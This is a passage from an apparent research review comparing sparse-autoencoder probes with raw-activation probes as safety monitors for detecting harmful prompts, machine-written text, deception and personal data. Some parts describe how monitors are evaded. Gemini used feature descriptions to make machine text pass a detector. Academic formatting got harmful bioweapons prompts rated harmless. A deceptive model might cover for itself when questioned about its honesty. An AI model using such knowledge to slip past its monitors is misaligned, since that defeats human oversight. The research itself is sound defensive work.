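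Discarding the badly described features barely reduced recall with the tuned SAEs, but it cut recall by a quarter with the released ones. Tuning may have produced more features for the words and formatting that separate the two kinds of text in COLING, and such features are easy to describe. A developer who plans to filter features by description may therefore need to tune an SAE first. The researchers used 185 hours of GPU time to tune all their versions.

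The filter may also be less dependable than the results suggest. It gives each feature one description and one score, and van der Ben and colleagues found that such scores can change a lot when someone repeats the test on different texts. To find out whether well-described features make better inputs than others, researchers would need to compare the filter with one that removes the same number of features at random.

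The two SAE classifiers built on the original Gemma also beat the fine-tuned detector on the test set, but that detector is not a raw-activation probe. Fine-tuning fitted the model's own weights to the training data, and the detector's AUROC was 0.998 on new texts of the same kind but 0.856 on the test set. The original Gemma had no such training, which may be why the classifiers built on it did better on unfamiliar text. The SAE itself is probably not the reason, because adding SAEs to the fine-tuned detector didn't help. Dugan and colleagues suspect that the original model already represents signs of machine writing in a form that a linear classifier can use. If so, a raw-activation probe might do just as well.

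### Rewriting text to test a description

These accuracy figures don't test the descriptions, so the researchers also checked whether the descriptions help predict what the classifier will do. They took 500 human-written and 500 machine-written documents, gave Gemini the description of one active feature at a time, and asked it to rewrite the document without that feature. If the description is right, the classifier's score should change by about as much as the feature had contributed to it.

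On COLING, the rank correlation between the expected and actual changes ranged from 0.41 to 0.62 for well-described features. The change went in the expected direction for 81% of features with the tuned SAEs, but for only 60% with the released SAEs, which is not much better than the 50% that guessing would give. The results were better on a collection of peer reviews of scientific papers, where the correlation was about 0.8 and the direction was right for 89% to 99% of features.

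The descriptions also helped Gemini fool the detector. When Gemini rewrote machine-written documents to sound more human without guidance, at most 8.7% of them passed as human. When it received the active features with their descriptions and rewrote the text three times, with an updated list each time, 60% to 100% passed, although it changed fewer than 40% of the tokens. This suggests that the lists contain most of what the detector relies on. It is also a reason to restrict who can see a safety monitor's explanations, because users could use them to work out what to change in a blocked message.

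### Auditing a detector that works too well

On the peer reviews, every classifier that Dugan and colleagues trained was almost perfect, even a simple one based on grammar and punctuation. This suggested that the dataset contained a giveaway, so the researchers read the descriptions of the most influential features. One, "double colons following bolded markdown section headers", fired on 54,293 reviews by GPT-4o and only 11 by people. Another, for an opening square bracket in a list, fired on 22,541 reviews by Llama and 7 by people. The word "see", used to direct the reader elsewhere, indicated a human reviewer.

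These descriptions are easy to check, and they explain the near-perfect scores. It is harder to decide whether the features are a flaw. A detector that relies on double colons will fail if a model formats its reviews differently, so Kantamneni and colleagues recommend removing formatting features. Dugan and colleagues reply that a pattern a model produces consistently is legitimate evidence, and that the operator of a detector should judge each case. Either way, the operator needs to know that the detector uses the feature, and could not learn this from the weights of a raw-activation probe.

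### A formatting feature in a bioweapons classifier

In an earlier audit in 2024, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found a more dangerous flaw when they trained classifiers to separate harmful from harmless prompts about bioweapons. Some classifiers used SAE features with an L1 penalty, and others used raw activations. The training prompts were machine-written.

The researchers read the prompts on which the features with the largest weights fired. One feature, whose large negative weight pushed the classifier towards "harmless", fired on instructions about academic formatting, such as word counts or italics, which have nothing to do with whether a request is dangerous. But it fired on 10% to 15% of the prompts in three of the machine-written datasets, and most of those prompts were harmless. The classifier had correctly learned a pattern that existed only because of how the data was generated.

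Removing the feature and retraining made the classifier worse on most of the machine-written datasets, because the pattern was useful there. It made no difference on the "human" dataset. A developer who looked only at machine-written test data would have judged the feature valuable and kept it.

The researchers used what they had learned about the feature to alter 300 harmful prompts, and both classifiers then rated almost all of them as harmless. When they instead looked for a weakness by inspecting the largest weights of the raw-activation classifier, the resulting changes did not often work on either classifier. The SAE features had therefore revealed a weakness that the raw-activation classifier shared but that inspecting its weights had not revealed. Adding harmful examples with academic formatting to the training data is the obvious repair, and it would work for either kind of classifier.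 A developer could even use an SAE only for the audit and deploy a raw-activation probe.

In this audit, people read the example prompts themselves instead of depending on automatic descriptions. An automatic description might have helped them find the feature sooner, but one such as "academic writing" might have seemed too ordinary to investigate.

The SAE classifier was also less affected by changes in the form of the text. The researchers translated one test set into several languages, including Korean and Hebrew, and converted some of it into base64, which encodes text as letters and digits. The SAE classifier had an AUROC of 0.96 on this set, compared with 0.90 for raw activations. When a student's question about recovering from pneumonia was written in text-message spelling, the raw-activation classifier put it in a different category, while the SAE classifier still rated it harmless.

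The comparison wasn't quite even, because the researchers had trained this SAE on a mixture with a large share of biology text that they didn't use to train the raw-activation classifier. In tests on Claude 3 Sonnet, the raw-activation classifier did slightly better on the "human" prompts. That result may matter more for a monitor, since real users write their own prompts. The researchers present all of this as preliminary work.

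They also trained a classifier on the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, and it did about as well as the other two classifiers. Where the features did worse than raw activations, adding this classifier's predictions to them closed the gap. So the part an SAE leaves out can contain a lot of information about harm that has no description.

### Removing features that a person judges irrelevant

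SHIFT turns this kind of audit into a method for repairing a classifier. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, tested it on short biographies from the Bias in Bios dataset. They trained a classifier built on Pythia 70M to tell professors from nurses, but all the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women. The classifier could therefore label every training example correctly by detecting only gender.

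The method has four steps:

1. Estimate how much each SAE feature affects the classifier's decisions, and keep those with a large effect. There were 67.
2. Read the texts on which each feature fires most strongly, and the words whose probabilities it changes, and decide whether it is relevant to the task. The researchers judged 55 to be irrelevant, mostly because they concerned gender.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero inside the model.
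4. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the same biased data.

On a balanced set of male and female professors and nurses, accuracy rose from 62% to 88.5% after step 3, and to 93% after step 4. To check the human judgements, the researchers used gender annotations to find the 55 features that contributed most to detecting gender. Removing those features also gave 88.5%. They could not apply SHIFT to neurons because almost none had a meaning they could recognise.

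The choice of dataset was a weakness. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, a 2025 Alignment Forum post, reports that deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mr" from the biographies worked just as well. The next table compares the methods. The last column gives the classifier's lowest accuracy among the four groups, one of which is male nurses.

| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy in the worst group |
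|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| Gendered words deleted | 93.7% | 89.2% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% |

The result for deleted words comes from a classifier on an earlier layer than the one used in the SHIFT experiment. On the SHIFT layer, deleting the words gave 86.5%, below SHIFT with retraining. But a developer could choose the better layer.

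The post also shows that ten of the 55 features mattered more than the other 45 combined. These ten came from the model's embedding, the stage at which each token's vector doesn't yet depend on its context. Removing only those ten gave an accuracy of 85.6%, with 72.3% in the worst group, compared with 84% and 58.5% when only the other 45 were removed. SHIFT may therefore have succeeded largely by indirectly deleting gendered words, and it might fail wherever deleting words fails.

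SHIFT is still useful because reading the features may reveal a problem that nobody suspected, while deleting gendered words requires already suspecting that gender is the problem. Gender was easy to suspect in the biographies, but few people would have thought of academic formatting in the bioweapons data.

Reading dozens of features for every classifier takes time, but a language model can do it instead. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to rate how related each feature was to gender and to each profession, from 0 to 4, based on five texts and the five tokens the feature promoted most. The model often gave related features a 0, so the researchers counted any score of 1 or more as related. After they adjusted the prompt to reduce disagreements, the model's agreement with human ratings was 0.44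 for gender and 0.58 for profession, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This agreement is modest, even though gender and profession are much simpler concepts than deception.

Karvonen and colleagues mainly wanted to compare SAEs by how well SHIFT works with them. The SAEs' results with and without the language model's judgement correlated at 0.81, so for that purpose they could often leave the judgement out. They also found that a single TopK SAE at one of the model's later layers reached 90% accuracy on the biographies, slightly better than the many older SAEs in the original experiment. This is some evidence that SHIFT can work without features from the embedding, although features in later layers may also respond to single words.

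*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) uses a sparse linear classifier to pick the influential features, and a person then removes the ones related to gender. This method needs fewer features and less computing time than SHIFT, but it is tested on the same biographies, so the test is no harder. The Alignment Forum post suggests a more useful test, which is whether SHIFT can improve a probe for deception. A list of forbidden words would help little there, because a lie can consist entirely of ordinary words.

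## Comparison with raw-activation probes on annotated benchmarks

An SAE probe is worth the extra work only if it detects more than a raw-activation probe or if its feature descriptions help someone inspect it. Study results differ on whether it detects more, largely because in some studies the SAE probe uses every token of a text while the raw-activation probe uses only the last one.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

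The SAE-feature probe and the raw-activation probe should use the same layer of the same model and the same training examples. They should also have equally effective token pooling, equally flexible classifiers, and the same amount of tuning effort. A difference in any of these can be mistaken for a difference between SAE features and raw activations.

Tuning matters because the best score from many attempts is partly due to luck. If a researcher tries 50 SAE probes and one raw-activation probe, and reports the best test score of each kind, the SAE probes will tend to score higher even if the features are no better. The usual safeguard is to choose among the attempts using separate validation data, and to use the test data only once.

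A fair comparison may need to pool raw activations and SAE features differently. Suppose a raw-activation probe has weights 1 and −1, and a text has two tokens with activations (3, 0) and (0, 3). The first token scores 3 and the second −3, so the text's highest token score is 3. If the researcher instead takes the maximum of each entry first, the result is (3, 3), which scores 0 and loses the signal. Taking each entry's maximum makes more sense for SAE features, because it records whether a concept appeared anywhere in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that Bricken and colleagues pooled both kinds of input this way when they found a slight advantage for SAE features.

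### Why an SAE cannot add information

An SAE computes its feature values z from the activation x and nothing else. If y is the right answer for a text, the mutual information therefore satisfies

I(y; z) ≤ I(y; x)

A sufficiently flexible classifier on x could do anything that a classifier on z can do. For linear probes, the SAE's reconstruction x̂ = Dz + b shows what goes missing. A raw-activation probe's score, leaving out its constant, splits into two parts:

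w·x = w·x̂ + w·(x − x̂)

An SAE probe that uses every feature can reproduce the first part exactly by weighting each feature by the dot product of w with that feature's direction. It can't reproduce the second part in general, because that part depends on the SAE's reconstruction error.

An SAE probe can express some rules that a linear probe on raw activations cannot, because the encoder sets low values to zero. For example, the SAE probe's score can depend on a concept only when that concept's value is above a threshold. A fair comparison should therefore include non-linear classifiers on raw activations.

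The other possible advantage is a better bias, meaning a tendency to learn the right rule when several fit the data. An activation in Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 entries, so a linear probe can almost always fit 20 examples perfectly, even with random labels. Most of the rules that fit will fail on new texts. A probe limited to a few features can learn fewer of these rules, which helps if one of those features tracks the concept.

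However, with so many features to choose from, some can match the labels by chance. If 131,072 features each fired on a random half of texts, about 128 of them would perfectly match the labels on ten examples. Most real features fire much less often, so chance matches are rarer.

### A test on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues ran the largest experiment of this kind, with 113 binary classification datasets. The tasks range from easy ones, such as detecting the phrase "living room" in a text, to hard ones, such as judging whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page or whether one sentence logically follows from another. A few relate more directly to monitoring, including detecting hate speech, toxic text and spam.

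They used only the last token's activations at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the best layer for raw-activation probes. For the SAE probes, they took the 16 or 128 features with the largest difference in means and fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty. They tested SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million features.

On raw activations they tried five kinds of classifier, with ten settings for each:

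- logistic regression
- logistic regression on the activations' main directions of variation
- nearest neighbours, which copies the answer of the most similar training examples
- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees
- a small neural network

The researchers tested whether a developer who already has these five would gain anything from SAE probes. In their "quiver of arrows" test, where each arrow is a classifier, the developer picks the classifier with the best validation AUROC, and the researchers record its test AUROC. They then add the SAE probes and repeat the choice. The change in test AUROC is the benefit of adding the SAE probes.

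Here is an invented example:

| Classifier | Validation AUROC | Test AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on raw activations | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Nearest neighbours on raw activations | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| SAE probe with 16 features | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| SAE probe with 128 features | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Without SAE probes, the developer picks logistic regression and gets 0.90. Adding SAE probes to the options leads the developer to pick the 128-feature probe, and the score falls to 0.89. More options help only if the developer can tell from the validation data which ones are actually better.

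With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test AUROC fell slightly. The researchers had expected this with so many examples. The four extra kinds of classifier don't explain the result, because plain logistic regression was most often the best of the five.

### Four harder conditions

A better bias should help most when the training data is poor, so the researchers made it worse in three ways and, in a fourth test, changed the test data:

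| Condition | What changed | How they compared the probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | From 2 to 1,024 training examples | Quiver of arrows |
| Class imbalance | From 5% to 95% of examples positive | Quiver of arrows |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training answers flipped | Logistic regression against one SAE probe |
| Distribution shift | Eight test sets with a changed language, wording or subject | Logistic regression against one SAE probe |

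They dropped the quiver test in the last two conditions because the validation data no longer resembled the test data and so couldn't guide the choice.

SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average performance at any level of scarcity, imbalance or noise. The procedure still chose them for up to 40 datasets, often when data was very scarce. With so few examples, most classifiers had a perfect validation score, and ties went to the SAE probe. If SAE probes had been better with few examples, this tie-breaking rule should have raised the average.

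In a post about the study, its lead authors, Subhash and Josh, write that they at first chose whichever method had the best test score, and SAE probes seemed to win on some very noisy datasets. When they chose by validation score instead, they could not reliably pick the better method, and they concluded that the wins were probably chance.

The SAE probe often did worse than logistic regression under distribution shift. One feature, described as responding to "mentions of living rooms or parlors", had an AUROC of 0.99 on English texts and 0.64 on French ones. It fired on the English phrase but not on the French translation, though its description doesn't mention English.

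The researchers also tried to improve the probes using the features' descriptions. A language model ranked the top eight features for each of three tasks by how relevant their descriptions were, and the researchers dropped the lowest-ranked ones. This raised AUROC by 0.02 on the living-room task and 0.05 on another, but did not help on the third. For living rooms, the model reasonably ranked a feature about laboratory equipment last, but that feature had the highest AUROC of the eight on the French texts, at 0.65. The researchers suspect that either the description was poor or the test set contained an accidental pattern.

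The main results were similar for Llama 3.1 8B. Newer SAE designs didn't help much. Performance rose slightly across eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, but this trend could easily be chance.

### Giving the raw-activation probe every token

All of these probes read only the last token, which puts SAE features at a disadvantage if their strength is in showing that a concept appeared somewhere earlier. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with each feature's maximum over the whole text. They also built a stronger raw-activation probe, called an attention probe, which learns which tokens to rely on. If xₜ is the activation at token t, its score is

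s = Σ aₜ(v·xₜ), where aₜ = exp(q·xₜ) / Σ exp(q·xᵤ)

The second sum runs over all tokens u in the text. The probe learns a vector v, which scores each token as in an ordinary linear probe, and a vector q, which determines how much each token counts. If q·xₜ is much higher for one token than for the rest, the attention probe's output is close to that token's score. If q is zero, the output is the mean of all the token scores.

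| SAE probe | Raw-activation probe | Datasets on which the SAE probe did better |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Maximum over tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Better of the two poolings, by validation score | Last token or attention, by validation score | 8.7% |

Most of the apparent gain from SAE features thus came from letting them use the whole text. These percentages correspond to only 1, 9 and 4 of the 46 datasets whose scores the paper lists. On 21 of those 46, last-token logistic regression already had an AUROC of at least 0.99, so no other probe could have done much better.

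Three of the harder datasets show how much the choice of baseline matters. The SAE column gives the best test score of six SAE probes, which is generous to them:

| Dataset | Raw, last token | Best of six SAE probes | Attention probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.722 | 0.788 | 0.812 |
| Places in Manhattan | 0.780 | 0.805 | 0.872 |
| Medical texts on digestive diseases | 0.618 | 0.686 | 0.655 |

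A study with only the first two columns would report a clear win for SAE features on all three.

### Finding faulty datasets without an SAE

SAE features can reveal accidental patterns in training data, as the academic-formatting feature did for Bricken and colleagues' bioweapons classifier. Kantamneni and colleagues found two more cases, then checked whether a raw-activation probe would also have revealed them.

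On a dataset of human- and machine-written text, one feature had an AUROC of 0.82 and fired mainly on full stops. The machine-written texts were more likely to end in a full stop, and the human ones in a space. The feature's automatic description was "statistical or numerical data and measurements", so the description alone would not have revealed the problem. The researchers then ran the logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text. It also scored highest on punctuation, which suggests the same fault.

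The second case was CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One feature fired on ungrammatical text, including sentences that CoLA labels as grammatical, such as "An example of these substances be tobacco." The logistic regression probe's most confident disagreements with CoLA included that sentence and others like it. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with CoLA on 25% of 1,000 sentences. An earlier check with human speakers had found 13% disagreement, so the models may have been too strict.

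On the sentences where the vote contradicted CoLA's labels, the single feature agreed with the vote more often than a 128-feature SAE probe did, and much more often than logistic regression. A single feature has little capacity to learn the dataset's mistakes. But all three were about equally accurate over the full set, so the single feature must have done worse on the sentences that CoLA had labelled correctly.

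Some of the other 113 datasets also have faults. In three of these datasets, one feature separated news topics with an AUROC of about 0.99, apparently by text length, though its description mentions mathematical and programming notation.

Subhash and Josh still consider this kind of inspection the strongest argument for using SAEs. Inspection was much easier with SAE features because Neuronpedia already had the examples and descriptions. They also expect the check on the raw-activation probe would miss a fault that was only the second or third strongest signal, since that kind of probe gives one combined score, while an SAE probe has many separate inputs.

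### Two studies that favoured SAE features

Other researchers reached more favourable results in 2025. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, tested SAE features on tasks such as toxicity and prompts designed to get round safety training. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, tested them on a version of GPT-4o at OpenAI. Neither study compared them with an attention probe:

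| Study | Input to the SAE probe | Input to the main raw-activation probe |
|---|---|---|
| Gallifant and colleagues | All features, added up over all tokens | Last token |
| Tillman and Mossing | 1,000 features, maximum over all tokens | Last token |

Gallifant and colleagues used three versions of Gemma 2. They added up each feature's values over the text, then set the total to 1 if it was above 1 and to 0 otherwise. A logistic regression on all these binary values usually did better than the last-token probe and a classifier based on word counts. For toxicity in several languages, its F1 score was 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 for the last-token probe and 0.75 to 0.80 for a small set of features chosen by difference in means.

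These results show that the whole set of SAE features, pooled over a text, makes a good input, but not that it is better than raw activations pooled over the same text. Gallifant and colleagues acknowledge the conflict with the results on 113 datasets and suggest that how the features were chosen may explain it. Turning the values into ones and zeros probably doesn't explain it, because doing so made Kantamneni and colleagues' own pooled probes worse.

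Tillman and Mossing tested probes on four tasks: detecting harassment, detecting violence, recognising the model's own wrong answers to factual questions, and judging whether a film review was positive. Their SAE had about 512,000 features. The pooled SAE probe beat the last-token raw-activation probe on most of the tasks. Taking the maximum of each raw entry across tokens lowered the raw-activation probe's scores. The SAE probe did much worse when it used only the last token, so its advantage depended on pooling.

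Film reviews were the exception. With few examples, the pooled SAE probe did worse on them than the last-token probes, perhaps because the last token's activations already encode the overall sentiment and earlier tokens mostly add noise.

They preferred a third method, which they call prompted probing. They add a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?" after the text to be checked, run the model on both, and train a raw-activation probe on the last token. To answer the question, the model has to combine information about violence from across the passage, so in effect it does the pooling itself.

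Prompted probes needed the fewest examples. With plenty of examples, they were about as good as pooled SAE probes, and combining the two methods added little. When the test data differed from the training data, SAE probes sometimes did worse than plain last-token probes that had scored the same on familiar data, while prompted probes did at least as well. However, prompted probes take more compute, because the model has to process every text again with the question attached. Tillman and Mossing therefore recommend SAE probes for developers who have plenty of examples but not enough compute for that second run. The comparison needed to support this advice is with an attention probe, which doesn't need a second run either.

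The moderation results also come from a small test set of 522 passages. The researchers describe only a training set and a test set, so they may have tuned the probes on the test scores. They mention that a much smaller model trained specifically for moderation matched or slightly outperformed their best methods.

### Comparing chosen features with random ones

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, used the same pooling for both kinds of probe. The paper is mainly about a fault in how researchers evaluate SAEs. In many models, a few extremely large activation values cause most of the variance to lie along a single direction. An SAE that reconstructs this direction well gets an excellent score even if it loses much of the remaining variance. Their SAEs for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that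 direction. A high reconstruction score is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has kept the information a probe uses.

For the probes, they used four public datasets on sentiment, news topics and emotions, and averaged over up to 64 tokens of each text. They chose SAE features by mutual information and fitted logistic regressions. For comparison, they also used 20 features picked at random from those that fire. The table shows accuracy for five of the eight models, averaged over the four datasets, where guessing would give about 35%:

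| Model | 20 random features | Best single feature | Best 20 features | Best 100 features | Raw activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 48% | 59% | 75% | 79% | 80% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 47% | 56% | 79% | 83% | 84% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 47% | 58% | 79% | 82% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46% | 58% | 79% | 83% | 86% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47% | 63% | 80% | 84% | 86% |

One well-chosen feature did better than 20 random ones, so the result depends on which features are chosen. With 20 well-chosen features, performance came within 5 to 7 points of the full activation. With 100, raw activations were still ahead on all eight models, by 1 to 4 points. A developer who wants a short list of features to inspect could reasonably accept that loss on tasks like these. However, the features were selected using annotated data, without reference to their descriptions.

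Pooling across tokens affected accuracy more than the choice between features and raw activations did. When the 20-feature probes used only the last token, their accuracy fell by 8 to 18 points. A study that pooled only the features or only the raw activations could easily reach the wrong conclusion about which works better.

These SAEs were small and trained on only 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text, so better ones might close more of the gap. Removing the dominant direction before training the SAE made important features much more consistent between training runs. But it changed the average accuracy of the 20-feature probes by less than a point, so the dominant direction doesn't seem to be the main limit on SAE probes' accuracy.

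### Choosing neurons from every layer

Developers can also choose a limited set of inputs without an SAE. Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety From Within*, do this with SIREN, a detector of harmful prompts and replies. It uses a model's neurons, which here include the individual entries of its activations, and works as follows:

1. Average each neuron's value over all tokens.
2. At every layer, fit a linear probe with an L1 penalty, and keep the neurons with the largest weights until they account for a set share of the total weight.
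3. Multiply the kept values by a number that reflects how well that layer's probe did on validation data.
4. Join the values from all layers and train a small neural network on them.

Jiao and colleagues compared SIREN with guard models, which are language models trained to judge whether a text is safe. In each comparison, both started from the same base model. SIREN's average F1 score across seven collections of harmful and harmless text was 86.7% on Qwen3 4B, compared with 83.4% for the guard model. On Llama 3.2 1B, the averages were 85.7% and 70.7%.

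This comparison favours SIREN, because the researchers trained it on examples from the same seven collections. Collections differ in what they count as harmful, so a guard model trained on other data can score lower because it applies a different definition. SIREN also did better on a set of reasoning texts that it had not trained on, which suggests that training on the same collections doesn't fully explain its advantage.

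Choosing neurons made little difference to accuracy. The next table shows the average F1 score for different shares of the total weight:

| Share of weight kept | Qwen3 0.6B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82.6% | 81.1% |
| 60% | 85.5% | 84.0% |
| 90% | 84.9% | 85.8% |
| 100% | 84.9% | 85.7% |

For Llama, 571 of about 32,700 neurons accounted for 60% of the weight, and 4,214 accounted for 90%. A small selection is therefore enough to get nearly the full score, as with SAE features, but keeping every neuron with a non-zero weight works about as well.

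Using every layer seems to matter more. The best single-layer linear probe on Qwen3 4B had an average F1 score of about 79%, roughly 8 points below SIREN. Some of that gain may come from SIREN's neural network, since the single-layer probes were linear. The study did not test SAE features from every layer with the same network, and comparisons of SAE and raw-activation probes on one layer can't show which type would do better in that setup. SIREN's neurons have no descriptions, so its developer can't use them to explain why it flagged a text.

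## Comparison with raw-activation probes on unfamiliar data and in deployment

A deployed monitor receives requests unlike anything in its training data, including attacks nobody had thought of when the developer built it. Many researchers expected SAE features to help most with such requests, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features has fewer chances to rely on accidental patterns, such as how the harmful examples are formatted.

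### Google DeepMind's test on harmful intent

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a test of this idea in the same research notes that proposed weighting scores by how often features fire. They wanted a task that matters outside interpretability research, so they chose detecting whether a user intends harm, even when the request includes a jailbreak, which is text designed to get round a model's safety training. A harmful request still counted as harmful if the model answered it.

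The team trained its probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. It also added instructions that turn a harmful request into a harmless one, such as asking only how many words the request contains.

| | Training data | Unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | HarmBench (harmful requests) and Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | AdvBench (harmful requests), prompts that models often refuse by mistake, and internal chat data |
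| Jailbreaks | Three role-playing prompts and a computer-generated string of characters | Two other jailbreak prompts |
| Instructions that remove the harm | Count the words; ignore this item in a list | Repeat the text in capitals; list synonyms |

A linear probe on the raw activations of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar data.

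No single SAE feature could fit even the training data. Five or more features closed most of the gap, and with about 20 the SAE probe was nearly perfect on familiar data. The SAE probe did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar data, while the raw-activation probe's performance barely changed. The researchers had predicted the opposite. The results were similar whether they chose the features by difference in means or with an L1 penalty.

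The released SAEs for this model were trained on web text formatted as user prompts, which included none of the model's own conversations. Fine-tuning them on chats closed about half of the gap to the raw-activation probe, and training new ones on chats worked about as well. Pooling doesn't explain the rest of the gap. Taking each feature's maximum over the text was only slightly better than reading the features at the marker that ends the user's turn, perhaps because the model gathers information about harm there.

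Some of the loss happened inside the SAE. The researchers trained another linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activation. The next table shows how much lower it scored than the probe on the original activation.

| SAE | Training data | Familiar test data | Unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The loss was 16 to 27 times as large on unfamiliar data as on familiar test data. A developer who tested only on familiar data would have concluded that the SAE discarded nothing important.

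The raw-activation probe scored 0.999, so no SAE probe could have beaten it by a meaningful amount. The experiment could show whether SAE features work as well as raw activations, but not whether they help on tasks where raw-activation probes fail.

### What might have gone wrong

Smith and colleagues offer four explanations:

- Harmful intent may not reduce to a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would need many features to express it.
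- The concepts may be simple, but the SAE learned them in a distorted form.
- The SAE may lack features for some of the concepts, so the probe has to approximate them with others.
- The SAE may represent accidental patterns as cleanly as it represents harm, so limiting the number of features does not favour the right ones.

The researchers suspect a mixture of distorted or missing features and accidental patterns. Better SAEs could fix the distorted or missing features. If accidental patterns are the problem, a person could read the features and remove the irrelevant ones.

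In an early version of the experiment, one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The harmless set included questions, while every harmful prompt was an instruction. The researchers found other differences, such as prompts that ended in brackets, and made the formatting uniform before the main comparison.

This helped both kinds of probe, so some of the raw-activation probe's excellent score may be due to an SAE. The researchers doubt they would have noticed the question marks with linear probes alone, although they accept that the check Kantamneni and colleagues ran on a raw-activation probe might have revealed them. They also point out that the fault was in the data, not the model. A developer could therefore inspect a dataset with one model's SAE and then train a raw-activation probe on another model.

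The team gave SAE research a lower priority after these results and other groups' disappointing results with SAEs for unlearning and steering. The team kept SAEs as a tool for investigating odd behaviour and faulty data.

### Marks's objection

Samuel Marks, who worked on SHIFT, the method in which people remove irrelevant features from a classifier, objected in the discussion of the post. He argued that a probe restricted to a few features might not generalise better even if an SAE split every activation perfectly into concepts people understand. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, a claim that is not specific to SAEs. He had never found the argument for that claim very strong.

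An invented example shows why he may be right. Suppose an SAE has three perfect features, for weapons, role play and computer code, and the training data contains only two kinds of text:

| Text | Weapons | Role play | Code | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: a request about weapons in a role play | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Training: a programming question in a role play | 0 | 1 | 1 | No |
| New: a request about weapons hidden in code | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |

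"Weapons present" and "code absent" fit the training data equally well, so a sparse probe could use either one. If it used "code absent", it would miss the new request, which contains code. Even though both features are flawless, the annotated data can't show which one to rely on, while a person who read their descriptions would know at once.

Marks would therefore accept a test in which people use their understanding to allow or forbid particular features. Smith and colleagues instead selected features using the annotated data.

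Neel Nanda, a co-author of the study, replied that this experiment was only one reason for the change of priorities. Other practical uses had failed, problems such as absorption and missing features had emerged, and the few successes seemed contrived. He would have been happy with an SAE probe slightly worse than a raw-activation probe, but a clear gap suggested to him that the SAEs had not found the right concepts, either because the model has no single concept of harmful intent or because the SAEs were poor. He added that the team disagreed about how much weight to give the probing result.

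Nanda's reply is a good reason not to build SAE probes from annotated data for this task. It does not show whether people can improve a probe by choosing features for their meaning, and there is little evidence on this. When Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model remove the features with the least relevant descriptions, AUROC on unfamiliar data rose on two of three tasks.

Marks thinks interpretability is most valuable where no data can isolate the problem. For example, one model might tell people what it believes, while another might tell them what it expects them to believe. If the same people label the answers right or wrong, both models can get the same labels, and a probe trained on those labels can't distinguish them. Someone who recognised a feature for each mechanism perhaps could. Another participant in the discussion doubted that developers would meet such cases often if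 they put as much work into creating data as into interpretability.

### Deception and other languages

In February 2025, the safety organisation Apollo Research published *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. Tillman and Mossing report that its raw-activation probes were good at detecting deceptive behaviour, and often better than methods that use only the text. In one version, the researchers asked the model a follow-up question and probed its activations then. Smith and colleagues report that Apollo also tried SAE probes, which did worse than the raw-activation probes. This agrees with Smith and colleagues' own result, on a concept that matters a great deal for monitoring, but it dates from early 2025 and is weak evidence about SAEs trained since.

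Tillman and Mossing add that Apollo did not test a model with a strong incentive to hide its deception. They worry that asking such a model about its honesty could prompt it to cover for its earlier output. A probe that only reads activations the model has already computed avoids this risk.

SAE probes for harassment and violence transferred worse than last-token raw-activation probes in two of four tests. The tests measured transfer from English training text to other languages, and between single messages and longer conversations. The SAE probes did worse when the language changed, while the change of format affected all the methods more evenly. This is consistent with the living-room feature that did not fire on French and the features that stopped firing in Serbian.

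### A detector for personal data at Rakuten

The clearest result in favour of SAE probes comes from a system in commercial use. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a detector for personal data in messages to AI agents at Rakuten, a large Japanese technology company. It must find names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses so that Rakuten can remove them before further processing. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it had a commercial interest in the outcome.

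Rakuten did not want to train on its customers' private information, so Goodfire trained every classifier on messages written by a language model, without access to real ones. The same shift from synthetic training data to real inputs is common in safety work, where real examples of an attack may be scarce or too sensitive to use.

The detector reads activations from a second, smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, rather than from the model that answers the user. It runs each message through this smaller model in pieces of up to 128 tokens. An SAE with 32,768 features, trained on English and Japanese web text, converts the activations from a middle layer into feature values. A classifier then decides whether each token belongs to one of the four kinds of personal data.

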